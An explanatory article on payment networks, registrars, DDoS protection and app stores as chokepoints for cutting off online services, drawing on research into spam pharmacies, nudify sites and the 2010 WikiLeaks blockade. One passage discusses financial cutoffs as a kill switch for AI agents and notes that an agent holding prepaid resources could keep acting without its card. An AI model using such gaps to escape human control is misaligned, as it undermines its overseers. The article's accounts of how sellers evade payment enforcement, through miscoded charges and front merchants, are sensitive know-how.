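# Payment processors, domain registrars and app stores as chokepoints for stopping online services

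## What an online service depends on, and what makes a dependency a chokepoint

Online services rely on payment processors to take money, domain registrars to have an address on the internet and app stores to get software onto phones. Any of these companies can drop a customer. A cutoff is a provider's withdrawal of its service for any reason. It is usually called deplatforming when the provider objects to what a person, group or site has said or done. Governments, copyright owners and campaigners have all pressed for cutoffs, often because the service they wanted to stop was in another country or ignored them. In the best-known early case, the large payment companies stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in 2010.

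The effect of cutting an online service off from a company it relies on depends on what the company did for the service and how hard that company is to replace. The same method might also be used on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software, accounts and services, because an agent that buys things has to buy them through some company.

### One visit and one purchase

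Suppose a small site sells sewing patterns to subscribers for a few dollars a month, at an address ending in .com. Its owner bought the address from a domain registrar, a company that sells names to the public. A domain registry operates each ending, and GoDaddy's *What is the difference between a registry, registrar and registrant?* identifies VeriSign as the registry for .com. The owner never deals with VeriSign. To change a setting, the owner asks the registrar, which sends the change to the registry, according to the glossary of ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that coordinates domain names. ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* describes a similar arrangement for contracts, in which the owner has an agreement with the registrar, and the registrar has agreements with ICANN and the registries.

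When a subscriber types the address, the browser looks up the name. The registry's master list for .com shows which servers hold the details of that name, and those servers return a numerical address. For many sites, this address belongs to a company such as Cloudflare, which provides protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. It filters out floods of hostile traffic and passes genuine requests to the host, the company whose computers store the pages and run the software.

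When the subscriber pays, the card details go to a payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal, which handles the payment between the seller, the banks and the card network. The card network, such as Visa, links the customer's bank to the bank that accepts card payments for the seller, and it sets the rules for both. If the owner also offers a phone app, Apple or Google reviews it and distributes it through an app store. A business that one person could run thus depends on seven outside companies, not counting the banks. The owner normally has a contract with only five of them, because the owner deals with the registry and the card network through other companies.

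### Out of reach, out of money, or unable to act

A cutoff can make a service unreachable to the public, leave it running without income, or leave it unable to act, meaning it can't buy, send, publish or give orders through other people's systems. The table shows which of these effects each company's refusal has on the sewing-pattern site.

| Who refuses | What stops at once | What the owner still has |
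|---|---|---|
| Registrar or registry | The name stops leading to the site | The server and its data, which another name could point to |
| DDoS protection | The filtering; the site itself fails only if someone attacks it | The name, the host and the income |
| Host | The pages and the software behind them | The name, and any backup copy |
| Payment processor | New sales through that account | A working site, and other processors to apply to |
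| Card network | Sales on that network's cards, whichever processor the owner uses | A working site, and other ways of paying |
| App store | New installations and updates | The website, and as a rule the copies already on phones |

A payment cutoff can eventually take a site offline, because a site with no income may stop paying its host. But hosting a small site costs little, and an owner who has savings or is committed to a cause may keep it running for years, so a cutoff meant to close a site may only reduce its income.

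The effect of the same refusal can also depend on the target. When a registry disables a domain name used by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely), the operator can no longer use that name to send the computers orders, but the public doesn't lose a website it used.

For an AI agent, losing the ability to act matters most. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton argues that withdrawing an agent's access to companies such as Visa and Stripe could work as a kill switch. An agent with money can hire people for tasks it cannot do, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise. Without money, Denton contends, it cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies only to actions that cost money. An agent that already had a prepaid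 server and some free accounts could keep writing, posting and sending messages after its card stopped working.

### Few providers, a visible customer, a costly replacement

A dependency becomes a chokepoint when few companies provide the service, those companies can identify a customer and refuse to serve it, and getting a replacement takes a lot of money or time. People who write about chokepoints tend to measure the number of providers because it is the easiest of the three to measure.

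DDoS protection looks like an extreme case of market concentration. According to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026), 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare on 16 July 2026, giving it 83.9% of the market for services of its type. In December 2025, when Cloudflare's share was 81.9%, Amazon's CloudFront was second at 6.3% and DDoS-Guard was fifth at 2.7% (W3Techs, 2025). Economists summarize such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentages, which reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. The December shares give roughly 6,800. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applies the same index to the servers that supply AI agents with tools.

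*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) matched 1.38 million address records to the companies that own the addresses, using ownership data from January 2026. Cloudflare's addresses accounted for 40.0% of the records, Amazon's for 16.9%, and those of the five largest companies together for 63.5%. These are shares of records rather than sites, so a company that assigns several addresses to one site counts for more.

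Market share shows how many customers a provider could hurt, but it is a much weaker guide to how badly any one of them would be hurt. W3Techs also found that 74.5% of websites used none of the protection services it monitors. A site that nobody attacks can manage without protection, so Cloudflare's refusal to serve it would do it little harm. A site under constant attack does need protection, but only from one provider, and a company with 2.7% of the market may protect it as well as the leader would.

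Not every company that can identify a customer sees it as its job to refuse service. A card network can tie each payment to a seller and has rules about who may sell, but protection companies have often been reluctant to refuse customers. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) records that, in the dispute over one extremist forum, the protection firm DiamWall claimed that it was not responsible for what its customers hosted and could not moderate it.

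### Why networks concentrate, and the trouble with small rivals

Farrell and Newman (2019), two political scientists writing about states, discuss why so few companies came to hold these positions. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, they describe the world economy as a set of networks, each made of nodes (banks, exchanges, computers) and the ties between them. They argue that these networks concentrate power, whereas liberal scholars had expected them to spread it out. A newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many connections, so early leads grow. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, and the firms at the centre learn more than the rest, which attracts still more partners. Once this pattern is established, a challenger with a better product must also persuade many users to switch at the same time.

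Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and the banks had come to depend on SWIFT instead. Farrell and Newman count Visa and Mastercard as the same kind of intermediary.

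A state with authority over such a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and laws and agencies that can compel it. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could cut foreign banks off from its financial system but had no comparable means of making its internet companies exclude anyone. Online cutoffs differ from their theory because a registrar or payment processor can drop a customer under its own terms of service, so a government or campaign without the power to order a cutoff may still get one by persuasion.

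In an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT (2023), Farrell reserved the term "weaponized interdependence" for cases where the target has "no very good alternatives". Australia refusing to sell coal to China would not qualify, because Chinese businesses would pay more and complain but would find coal elsewhere.

The main objection is that targets find or build alternatives. Farrell and Newman accept much of this. They expect states that fear a cutoff to insulate themselves, and note that China rethought its reliance on foreign chips after Washington cut the telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, goes further, arguing that many attempts at coercion have failed because the targets saw them coming, and that controlling a hub makes a state more likely to try coercion but doesn't guarantee success. He still thought rival networks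 were very hard to build from scratch, and judged the efforts to replace the dollar feeble.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a country's power over a target rises disproportionately as its control of an input nears 100%. At 95% control, the target has almost no alternatives. At 85% it has real options, and a rival supplier with a tenth of the market is enough to let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues estimate that a fall from 95% to 85% can reduce power as much as a fall from 85% to 50%. In their example, Russia prepared for sanctions after 2014, and the share of its imported financial services controlled by the United States and its allies fell from 94% to 84%. The allies' financial power over Russia, modelled as the profit that firms would lose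 without access, roughly halved. The economists suggest that this contributed to the muted effect of the later sanctions.

Drezner may be right that nobody is about to replace the dollar, but the dollar may still have lost much of its force as a threat, because an alternative only has to be good enough for the target. This is even more true for a small website, which needs one registrar and one way of taking payment, not a tenth of a world market. But the seller of sewing patterns has to find an existing company that will accept the business, whereas Russia had years and a state's budget to develop its own payment system.

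### How many refusals it takes

In a simple model, n companies could replace the lost provider, and each independently refuses the target with probability p. The chance that all of them refuse, leaving the target without a replacement, is pⁿ.

Suppose each company has a 99% chance of refusing the target, a harsh figure invented for illustration. If only two substitutes exist, both refuse in about 98% of cases (0.99² = 0.9801). If 900 exist, the chance that all refuse is about 0.01% (0.99⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001). The target can expect nine acceptances if it applies to all 900, but it would need about a hundred applications on average to get the first. The work of finding a replacement can therefore hurt the target even if it eventually succeeds. Denton similarly argues that imperfect enforcement of money-laundering controls can still put enough friction in the way.

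A provider can be replaced only by another of the same type, so a registrar cannot stand in for a card network. A seller that needs both, and can choose among 900 registrars but only two card networks, is in about as much danger of being cut off as if it needed only a card network.

The model's weak assumption is that each company decides "whatever the others do". Companies in the same trade often answer to the same rules, as every bank that accepts Visa payments for sellers works under Visa's. A newspaper story or a minister's letter reaches all of them in the same week. Many also share a supplier. Smaller sellers of domain names are often resellers for larger accredited registrars, according to DNSimple's *Three Rs of Domain Names* (2016). The web company one.com supplies many domain endings through a partner called Ascio, according to its help page *What is a registry, registrar and registrant?*.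 If 900 shops resell for ten wholesalers, and the wholesalers decide, then n is ten and the chance of finding nobody is 0.90.

Shared pressure also raises the chance that every company refuses. If 900 companies each refuse 99% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all of them refuse is about 0.0001. If one case in ten is so notorious that they all refuse together, and each company's overall refusal rate stays at 99%, that chance rises to about 0.10, roughly 850 times higher. With two companies, the same change makes almost no difference because the chance was already 98%. This happens because pⁿ, the chance that n companies all refuse when each refuses with probability p, curves upward. When p varies between cases, the average of pⁿ is never less than the average p raised to the power n. A long list of providers therefore protects an obscure target far better than a notorious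 one.

But the chance that every company refuses a target cannot exceed the chance that the most willing one does, however closely their decisions move together. If one of 900 providers refuses the target only one time in five, the chance that the target finds no provider is at most 0.2, even if the other 899 always refuse. Sanctions researchers call a country that steps in to support a target a "black knight", and Drezner lists the absence of one among the conditions under which sanctions usually work. Online, a black knight can be a single company that sees a business opportunity in serving customers everyone else has dropped.

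## Card payments: how a seller is cut off, and what the measurements show

To take cards, a seller needs a merchant account at a bank willing to accept card payments on its behalf, called an acquiring bank. How well a payment cutoff works therefore depends on how few banks will accept a seller that others have dropped, and how much it costs the seller depends on how long the seller goes without an account. Researchers measured both between 2010 and 2012 by buying from shops that advertised through spam.

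### Five parties to one payment

Every Visa or Mastercard payment involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the acquiring bank and the merchant (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012).

When someone subscribes to the sewing-pattern site, its payment processor passes the card number and price to the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank identifies the issuing bank from the card number's first six digits and asks it for authorization over the card network. The issuing bank can see the amount, the country, an identification number for the acquiring bank and a four-digit merchant category code for the seller's line of business, such as 5912 for pharmacies. If it approves, it sets the money aside and the approval goes back to the site. The banks transfer the money later, often within a day, when they settle a batch of payments.

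The acquiring bank still carries a risk after that, because cardholders can dispute a payment many months later and the bank has to cover the refund if the seller has disappeared. Banks therefore charge sellers according to risk. An ordinary shop may pay under 2% of each sale, while a provider that accepts high-risk sellers, such as online pharmacies, may charge 10% or more. These providers also commonly hold back 10% of a seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day holdback, a seller with sales of $1 million a month would have about $600,000 withheld, and could lose all of it after a complaint of criminal conduct.

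Many sellers never deal directly with an acquiring bank. Sales agents sign up merchants for a bank, and payment service providers take on many small sellers under the provider's own contract with a bank. Some agents abuse this position by registering shell companies, opening merchant accounts for them, and running other sellers' payments through those accounts.

### From a test purchase to a closed account

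A complaint against a seller of counterfeit goods goes through these steps:

1. The brand owner, or an investigator working for it, buys something from the site with a card.
2. The payment record identifies the acquiring bank and the merchant account, neither of which appears on the website.
3. The brand owner sends its evidence to the card network, which asks the acquiring bank to act.
4. If the bank does nothing, the network can fine it, raise the fine for each further violation, and eventually bar it from providing merchant accounts.
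5. The bank closes the account.
6. The seller looks for another bank, and may forfeit the revenue that the old one was holding.

Brand owners, payment companies and the White House's coordinator for intellectual property enforcement agreed on this kind of complaint in the second half of 2010. In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks signing new high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity capital. That September, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group, announced a portal where its members could report sites.

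The procedure works across borders because it threatens the bank. A bank in Baku or Riga may owe an American drug company nothing under local law, but it has to obey Visa's rules to keep handling Visa payments.

### Registrars, hosts and banks compared

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues made the case for targeting banks in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and picked out the sites selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and pirated software. These sites belonged to 45 affiliate programs, which together used 69,002 domain names. An affiliate program runs the shop, takes payments and arranges delivery. Independent advertisers, including spammers, bring in customers for a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

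A single sale can involve many companies. In one order, a spam email advertising Viagra led to a .ru domain bought from a Russian registrar, with a name server in China and a host in Brazil. The payment page came from a machine in Turkey, and the money went to Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan. A supplier in Chennai posted the goods, which arrived ten days later.

The researchers attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards to find out which banks took the money, and the card issuer gave them the transaction records. Authorization was reached in 76 purchases, which revealed the acquiring bank, and 56 settled. The researchers counted 13 acquiring banks for the 76 purchases, although a table in their paper lists 14.

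Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers weighted each program by how much of the spam promoted it, not by its revenue, so a heavily advertised program could count for more than one with higher sales. They also assumed that every site in a program used the same bank, which their test purchases supported with two exceptions.

Registrars and hosts were concentrated too, if less so:

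| What the seller needs | Largest provider's share of the spam-advertised trade | Alternatives in 2011 | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | NauNet, a Russian registrar: almost 40% of domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 a name when bought in bulk |
| Web host | Evolva, a Romanian company: over 10% of web servers | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month from a host that ignores complaints |
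| Acquiring bank | Azerigazbank: over 60% of payments, weighted by spam | Few banks that would knowingly take high-risk sellers | Setup fees, a holdback, and at least five days' wait |

Levchenko and colleagues judged that persuading NauNet to drop its spammers would not have hurt them much, since they could quickly go elsewhere. They defined the business impact of a cutoff as the replacement cost, which is what the seller pays for an equivalent service, plus the revenue the seller loses in the meantime. They couldn't put exact values on either, but thought the gap between banks and everything else was large enough to compare them anyway.

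A hypothetical seller with sales of $10,000 a day would lose about $400 in sales, plus a dollar for a new name, if it took an hour to replace a suspended domain. If it took five days to open a new merchant account, it would lose $50,000 in sales, plus whatever the old bank kept. Closing a merchant account also affects every site whose payments go through it, whereas suspending a domain removes one address among thousands.

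The researchers showed in 2011 that few banks served these sellers, but acknowledged a gap in their evidence, since hardly anyone was yet pressing those banks to stop. They kept placing orders over the next four months and found that many programs stayed with the same bank, while nearly all those that moved went to banks already on the list. The only new bank was Bank Standard, which took over several large pharmacy programs from Azerigazbank, also in Azerbaijan. One order that failed for lack of funds went immediately to two more banks, which suggests that some payment processors already had several to choose from. Although few banks were willing to serve these sellers, a seller dropped by one could still find another.

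Levchenko and colleagues doubted that complaints to acquiring banks would do much, because they expected a complaint to take longer than opening a new account, and because selling these goods might be legal in the banks' own countries. They preferred that American issuing banks refuse certain categories of online payment to banks on a blacklist, much as the issuing banks already did for some gambling payments. A few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could change banks.

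### What happened after a complaint

Brand owners used the complaint route anyway, so McCoy and colleagues could test it. The researchers followed 40 affiliate programs for about two years, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling pirated software, and included the 76 purchases from the earlier study. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded, through 30 acquiring banks. The researchers also obtained the dates and targets of about 170 complaints that brand owners had made, starting in November 2011, against the merchant accounts of more than 25 programs.

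Complaints led to account closures, and in all but a handful of cases the account stopped appearing in the data within 30 days of the complaint. PharmCash, a mid-sized pharmacy program, was one of the slower cases. It had one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia, and both disappeared within two months of complaints in November 2011. The program opened a new account at each bank, then moved to two Chinese banks after another round of complaints.

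To see what an account closure did to a seller, the researchers looked at the next purchase from the same program after an account fell out of use. They did this for 48 accounts that had drawn a complaint and 185 that had not. After a complaint, 69% of the next purchases went through a new bank and 21% failed, meaning that the researchers made no further successful purchase from that program. Without a complaint, 45% went through a new bank and 18% failed. Splitting the accounts by sector changes the picture:

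| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| New bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

In both sectors, a complaint made a seller much less likely to stay with its bank. For the two sectors combined, a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Even a seller that found a new bank lost sales during the search and probably lost the holdback as well, which in many cases could exceed $1 million.

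The evidence that complaints put sellers out of business is weaker. Among software accounts, the failure rate roughly doubled, from 18% without a complaint to 38% after one. But that was only six of 16 accounts, compared with about three at the lower rate. If complaints had made no difference, chance would still produce a rise at least this large about 11% of the time, according to a one-sided Fisher exact test. Even this overstates the evidence, because the test treats the accounts as independent when several could belong to one program. For pharmacies, failures were slightly less common after a complaint than without one, and two more failures among the 32 accounts would have closed the gap.

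The data have other weaknesses. Every account in the comparison had already stopped working, including the 185 that drew no complaint, so the 18% failure rate shows how often sellers failed to recover after losing an account for other reasons. Brand owners chose whom to complain about, and they may have picked the most prominent programs, which probably had better connections to banks. Some sellers may have refused orders because they suspected an investigator, while still being able to take payments from everyone else. The purchases tracked only Visa accounts, although Mastercard accounts appear to have been much harder for pharmacies to get.

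### Why persistence mattered

Forum posts and messages to affiliates support the software result better than the numbers do. In late November 2011, OEMPay's operators told affiliates that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing the program while they looked for another bank. A participant on a Russian-speaking forum wrote that all the programs selling pirated software had closed. The researchers had access to the forums and several of the programs, so they could compare these reports with their own failed orders.

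McCoy and colleagues attributed the difference between the software and drug sectors to how brand owners pursued their complaints. One large software company complained about every program selling pirated software, and then about each new account they opened. Even banks and agents that specialized in high-risk sellers had little reason to accept a customer whose account was sure to draw a complaint within weeks. Drug companies had covered less of their market, which was bigger and more profitable and had more experienced sellers.

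In a simple model, repeated account closures sharply reduce the time a seller can take cards. If an account lasts L days and a replacement takes s days to open, the seller can take cards for a fraction L/(L + s) of the time. If a replacement takes 14 days, a seller that loses one account a year can take cards about 96% of the time. This falls to 68% if a complaint closes every account after 30 days. Under a 90-day holdback, these 30-day accounts also close before the seller has received any of the held-back revenue.

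Sellers can keep taking card payments after losing an account if they have spares. Mailien, a large pharmacy program, used one account at a time, and the researchers' orders failed while it was switching. 33Drugs, another program, had accounts at four banks over the same months and could send an order through whichever was working. Spare accounts cost money to open and maintain, but a brand owner then has to find and close all of them at about the same time to stop the payments.

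Two things complicate the campaign's success against pirated software. Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that had handled most of the software payments, was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis in the same month that the complaints began, so some programs would have had to move anyway. Two other programs, which the researchers call OmegabidSoft and CD OEM, removed the complaining company's products but kept selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, and the two programs kept their accounts at B+S Card Service and Wirecard.

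### How sellers adapted

Because every complaint started with a test purchase, sellers tried to spot test purchasers. Fourteen pharmacy programs phoned customers to check orders before taking payment. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence or card statement, and one asked for a prescription. Some refused cards from particular issuing banks, so the researchers had to find several issuers.

These checks also drove away real customers. After the pharmacy program RxPayouts began asking new customers for photo identification, one of its advertisers reported that only about 10% of his orders went through. Some programs sold only to existing customers, although repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales at such pharmacies. A brand owner could thus reduce a seller's income by making it afraid of new customers, even if its account stayed open.

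Miscoding was a bigger threat to the complaint system. When the study began in 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct category code. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes as high-risk, sellers and their processors began to label the payments as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. Almost half of the pharmacy payments in the last eight months of the study had the wrong code, as did about 70% in the last two months. This weakens the remedy that Levchenko and colleagues had proposed, since an issuing bank can't refuse a category of payment if the seller lies about the category. But miscoding also puts the seller at risk. It breaks the card networks' rules whatever the goods are, so people can complain about it without owning a brand, and many banks close such accounts as soon as they hear of them.

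Some sellers hid by taking payments through other businesses' merchant accounts. One program selling software used the account of a Spanish car rental agency, and two pharmacy programs used that of an online wallet company. Programs that lost card payments altogether tried Western Union, bank transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. Few people buying cheap office software in 2012 would have known how to pay in Bitcoin, and McCoy and colleagues reported that, by all accounts, neither Bitcoin nor PayPal had been successful for software sellers.

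By 2016 these tricks had become a business. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016), a conference talk, described "rogue payment facilitators" that sold card processing to counterfeit shops. They combined ordinary anti-fraud software with blacklists of suspected test purchasers, and shared those lists with one another. Once one facilitator had identified an investigator, several shops could turn that person away.

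### Whether the results still hold

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2012 measurement, in which researchers knew the date of each complaint and kept buying afterwards. More recent evidence shows how sellers get paid today and what happened after a few individual cutoffs, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate to compare with the 38% for software.

DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, sell attacks on other people's websites. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against them, reports that PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, after which their revenue dropped significantly and they switched to cryptocurrency. The trade survived, and police were still shutting down booters in December 2018, when eight went offline at once. As in the 2012 results, losing a familiar way to pay hurt sellers. But booters got further with cryptocurrency than the software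 sellers had, probably in part because people buying cyberattacks are more likely to own some.

The 2012 software figures are still the closest thing to a direct test for piracy, but they cover shops that charged for copies. Sites that give copies away have no card payments from visitors to lose.

The most active dispute today concerns "nudify" sites, which use AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 such sites, which together drew over 40 million unique visitors a month and sold images for as little as $1. Their business resembles that of the spam shops. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research company Graphika covering August 2025 to March 2026, found that nudify sites run many domains leading to the same service and pay affiliates a share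 of revenue for bringing in customers. One service claimed its affiliates had earned $2.6 million, but Patane could not verify this.

Several of these sites hide their payments much as the pharmacies did. CBS News found that the nudify site Clothoff offered PayPal, credit cards and Google Pay. An investigator found that Clothoff and similar sites redirected customers' payments through phony websites that pretended to sell things like flowers and photography lessons. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) examined four payment sites behind such a network. All four used the same template, and three named the same company as copyright holder.

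*Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how acquiring banks check new merchants, explains why such a front can pass. A bank may verify that a company exists, that its tax number is real and that its owner is who they claim to be. A flower shop that sells no flowers can pass all three checks, which fail because a different company is making the sales. The paper gives this as an illustration and doesn't estimate how common it is.

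Other sites put a lawful payment company between themselves and the card. The investigative publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites in 2025 and found that some accepted card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that many sites display the logos of mainstream payment companies to win customers' trust, but often route the payment through a cryptocurrency intermediary. The card network may then see only a purchase from the intermediary. Some sites, and most Telegram bots that make nudified images, accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. The cardholder's bank then sees a payment to Apple or Google, and only Telegram or the app store can refuse the sale.

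A test purchase still works against a seller posing as a flower shop, because the payment record leads to the merchant account whatever the shop claims to sell. If the seller uses an intermediary, the record leads to a company with many lawful customers, and the complainant has to persuade that company to find and drop the seller. Based on Luxury Fintech and the company behind three of the four payment sites in Bellingcat's investigation, few intermediaries may be involved, as few banks were in 2011. This remains a guess, because neither investigation measured what share of the payments went through these intermediaries.

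Payment companies do cut off sites in this area. Civitai, a lawful platform for sharing AI image models, lost its card processor in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. But the nudify trade as a whole does not appear to be short of money. Indicator (2025) found that ten of the top sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Visits are a poor measure of sales because most nudify tools give away a few images free, so a payment cutoff could reduce a site's income without reducing its traffic. The figures do suggest that nobody had yet done to nudify sites what the software company did to its pirates in 2011.

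Part of the reason may be that nobody has the same power to complain, or as much money at stake. A software company could afford to pursue every program for months, and its trademark gave it the right to do so. A person whose photograph ends up on a nudify site usually has neither a trademark nor a budget for test purchases. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms that host such images to remove them within 48 hours of a notice, but it places no specific duties on payment networks, according to the trade publication Payment Expert (2025). Researchers are also wary of buying from these sites. Patane's team tested none of the services it described, although a buyer could trace the payment by buying credits without making an image.

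In August 2025, a large group of State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. They asked how the companies identify sellers of deepfake tools and cut off their payments, and urged them to look for such sellers instead of waiting for notice. The letter cites logos on the sellers' web pages as evidence that they used these companies. Many nudify sites display logos of companies that never handle their payments, so the logos are weak evidence for a complaint. The 2011 researchers identified a shop's bank by paying the shop and reading the transaction record, and that method would still distinguish a site with a merchant account from one that only claims to take cards.

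## WikiLeaks in 2010 and later payment cutoffs made under pressure

The shops that McCoy and colleagues studied lost their merchant accounts because a brand owner could show that they sold pirated or unlicensed goods. Payment companies have also dropped customers because officials, journalists or campaigners objected to them, although no court had found those customers to be breaking the law. Such a customer is often too notorious to find another provider easily, but it may have supporters who will go to some trouble to keep paying it.

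### How WikiLeaks lost its payment companies

WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents that sources send it, relied on small donations in 2010. Many of them came through the Wau Holland Foundation, a German charity. The foundation received about €1.3 million for WikiLeaks that year, and the average gift was €24.70, according to WL Central's *Wau Holland Foundation submits annual report on Wikileaks donations* (2011). WikiLeaks supporters run WL Central, but the figures come from the foundation's accounts. About 35% of the donations through the foundation's PayPal account came from the United States, Deseret News reported.

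On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing a collection of about 250,000 US State Department cables. Four large American payment companies withdrew within three weeks:

| Company | Date in December 2010 | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | About the 4th | Its rules bar accounts that encourage or help others to break the law |
| Mastercard | 6th–7th | Its rules bar customers from taking part in or aiding illegal acts |
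| Visa | 7th | It was suspending payments while it looked into WikiLeaks' business |
| Bank of America | 17th–18th | WikiLeaks' activities might conflict with the bank's internal policies |

WikiLeaks (2011) also counted Western Union among the companies in the blockade, and dated the whole blockade from 7 December. None of the companies cited a criminal charge over the cables, because none had been brought. US prosecutors charged WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, years later, and in June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information.

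Visa ordered Teller, a Norwegian card-payment company, to investigate Sunshine Press, the Icelandic company behind WikiLeaks. The Associated Press reported in January 2011 that Teller had found no breach of Icelandic law or of Visa's rules. Visa Europe kept the block in place anyway, saying its own inquiry wasn't finished.

Slashdot's *WikiLeaks, Money, and Ron Paul* noted in December 2010 that PayPal would handle no more donations to WikiLeaks but had agreed to release the funds it was holding. Xipwire, a small mobile payment firm, offered to take PayPal's place. WikiLeaks also lost its hosting at Amazon and its domain service at EveryDNS in early December, but replaced both within days.

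### What officials did

The day before the cables appeared, the State Department sent Assange and his lawyer a letter calling WikiLeaks' activities illegal. In remarks quoted by Information Today, PayPal vice president Osama Bedier said that PayPal's policy group "had to take a decision to suspend the account" after that letter. PayPal then said that no government body had contacted it, although Bedier's remarks had sounded like an admission that it had acted on a government request.

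Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's Homeland Security committee, publicly called on companies hosting WikiLeaks to drop it. Amazon removed the site the day after his staff questioned the company, but denied that this was the reason. French officials warned of "consequences" for companies that helped keep the site online.

In January 2011, Representative Peter King asked the US Treasury to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, which would have barred American companies from dealing with it. The Treasury declined, saying it lacked evidence that WikiLeaks met the criteria. The government therefore chose not to use a legal means of ordering the cutoff that the payment companies had already made a month earlier.

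Commentators disagree about how far political pressure caused the cutoffs. Crooked Timber's *State Power and the Response to Wikileaks* (2010), a blog post written as events unfolded, expressed "no doubt" that American political pressure had caused Amazon, EveryDNS, PayPal and the Swiss post office's bank to act, but it inferred this from the timing. Watters (2010), in *The Weakest Link*, thought that EveryDNS, at least, had not acted for political reasons. EveryDNS said that attacks aimed at WikiLeaks were endangering its other customers.

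The legal scholar Benkler (2011), in *WikiLeaks and the PROTECT-IP Act*, described how such pressure can work without an order. An official says or implies that the target has broken the law, and companies worried about their image drop it. The First Amendment would prevent the official from shutting the target down directly, but it doesn't bind the companies, so the official gets a result that the law forbids the state to pursue. Benkler held Lieberman responsible for this, and "more opaquely" the Obama administration. The public record supports the claim about Lieberman better, because his demand was public and specific, whereas the administration's documented part is one letter to the target and a refusal to impose sanctions.

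### How much money WikiLeaks lost

WikiLeaks said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue, and news reports repeated the figure for years. According to Datamation's *WikiLeaks Suspends Publishing to Fight Financial Blockade* (2011), Assange said donations had fallen from an average of €100,000 a month to €6,000 or €7,000. Datamation prints the second amount as a yearly figure, but only a monthly one fits the 95% claim, since a fall from €100,000 to €6,500 is about 94%.

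The Wau Holland Foundation's accounts are the best check on this, because the foundation reported what it received and how:

| Period | Route | Donations to WikiLeaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Wau Holland, all routes | Over €1.3 million |
| 1–4 December 2010 | Wau Holland, PayPal | €103,000 |
| December 2010 | Wau Holland, bank transfer | €400,000 |
| 2012 | Wau Holland, all routes | Almost €69,000 |
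| 17 December 2012 – 3 February 2013 | Freedom of the Press Foundation | About $82,000 |

The foundation's 2012 donation total, which Computerworld New Zealand took from its transparency report, was 95% below the 2010 total, but 2010 was an unusual year. December alone brought in about €500,000, nearly two-fifths of that year's total, during heavy news coverage of the cables. Excluding December, donations averaged about €72,000 a month in 2010 and less than €6,000 a month in 2012, still a fall of 92%. The rest of 2010 was also unusual, since in April WikiLeaks released video of a US helicopter attack in Baghdad, and later in the year it released large collections of military records.

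Donations did fall, and the dispute is over how much of the fall the payment companies caused. Donations also followed the news. VCPOST's *WikiLeaks donations decline in past 2 years* (2013) reports that they rose to about €1,000 a day when Edward Snowden, the former US National Security Agency contractor, revealed American surveillance programmes, then dropped to around €100 a day. This tenfold swing within weeks, with no new cutoff to explain it, suggests that WikiLeaks would have lost much of its 2010 donation income even without the payment cutoffs.

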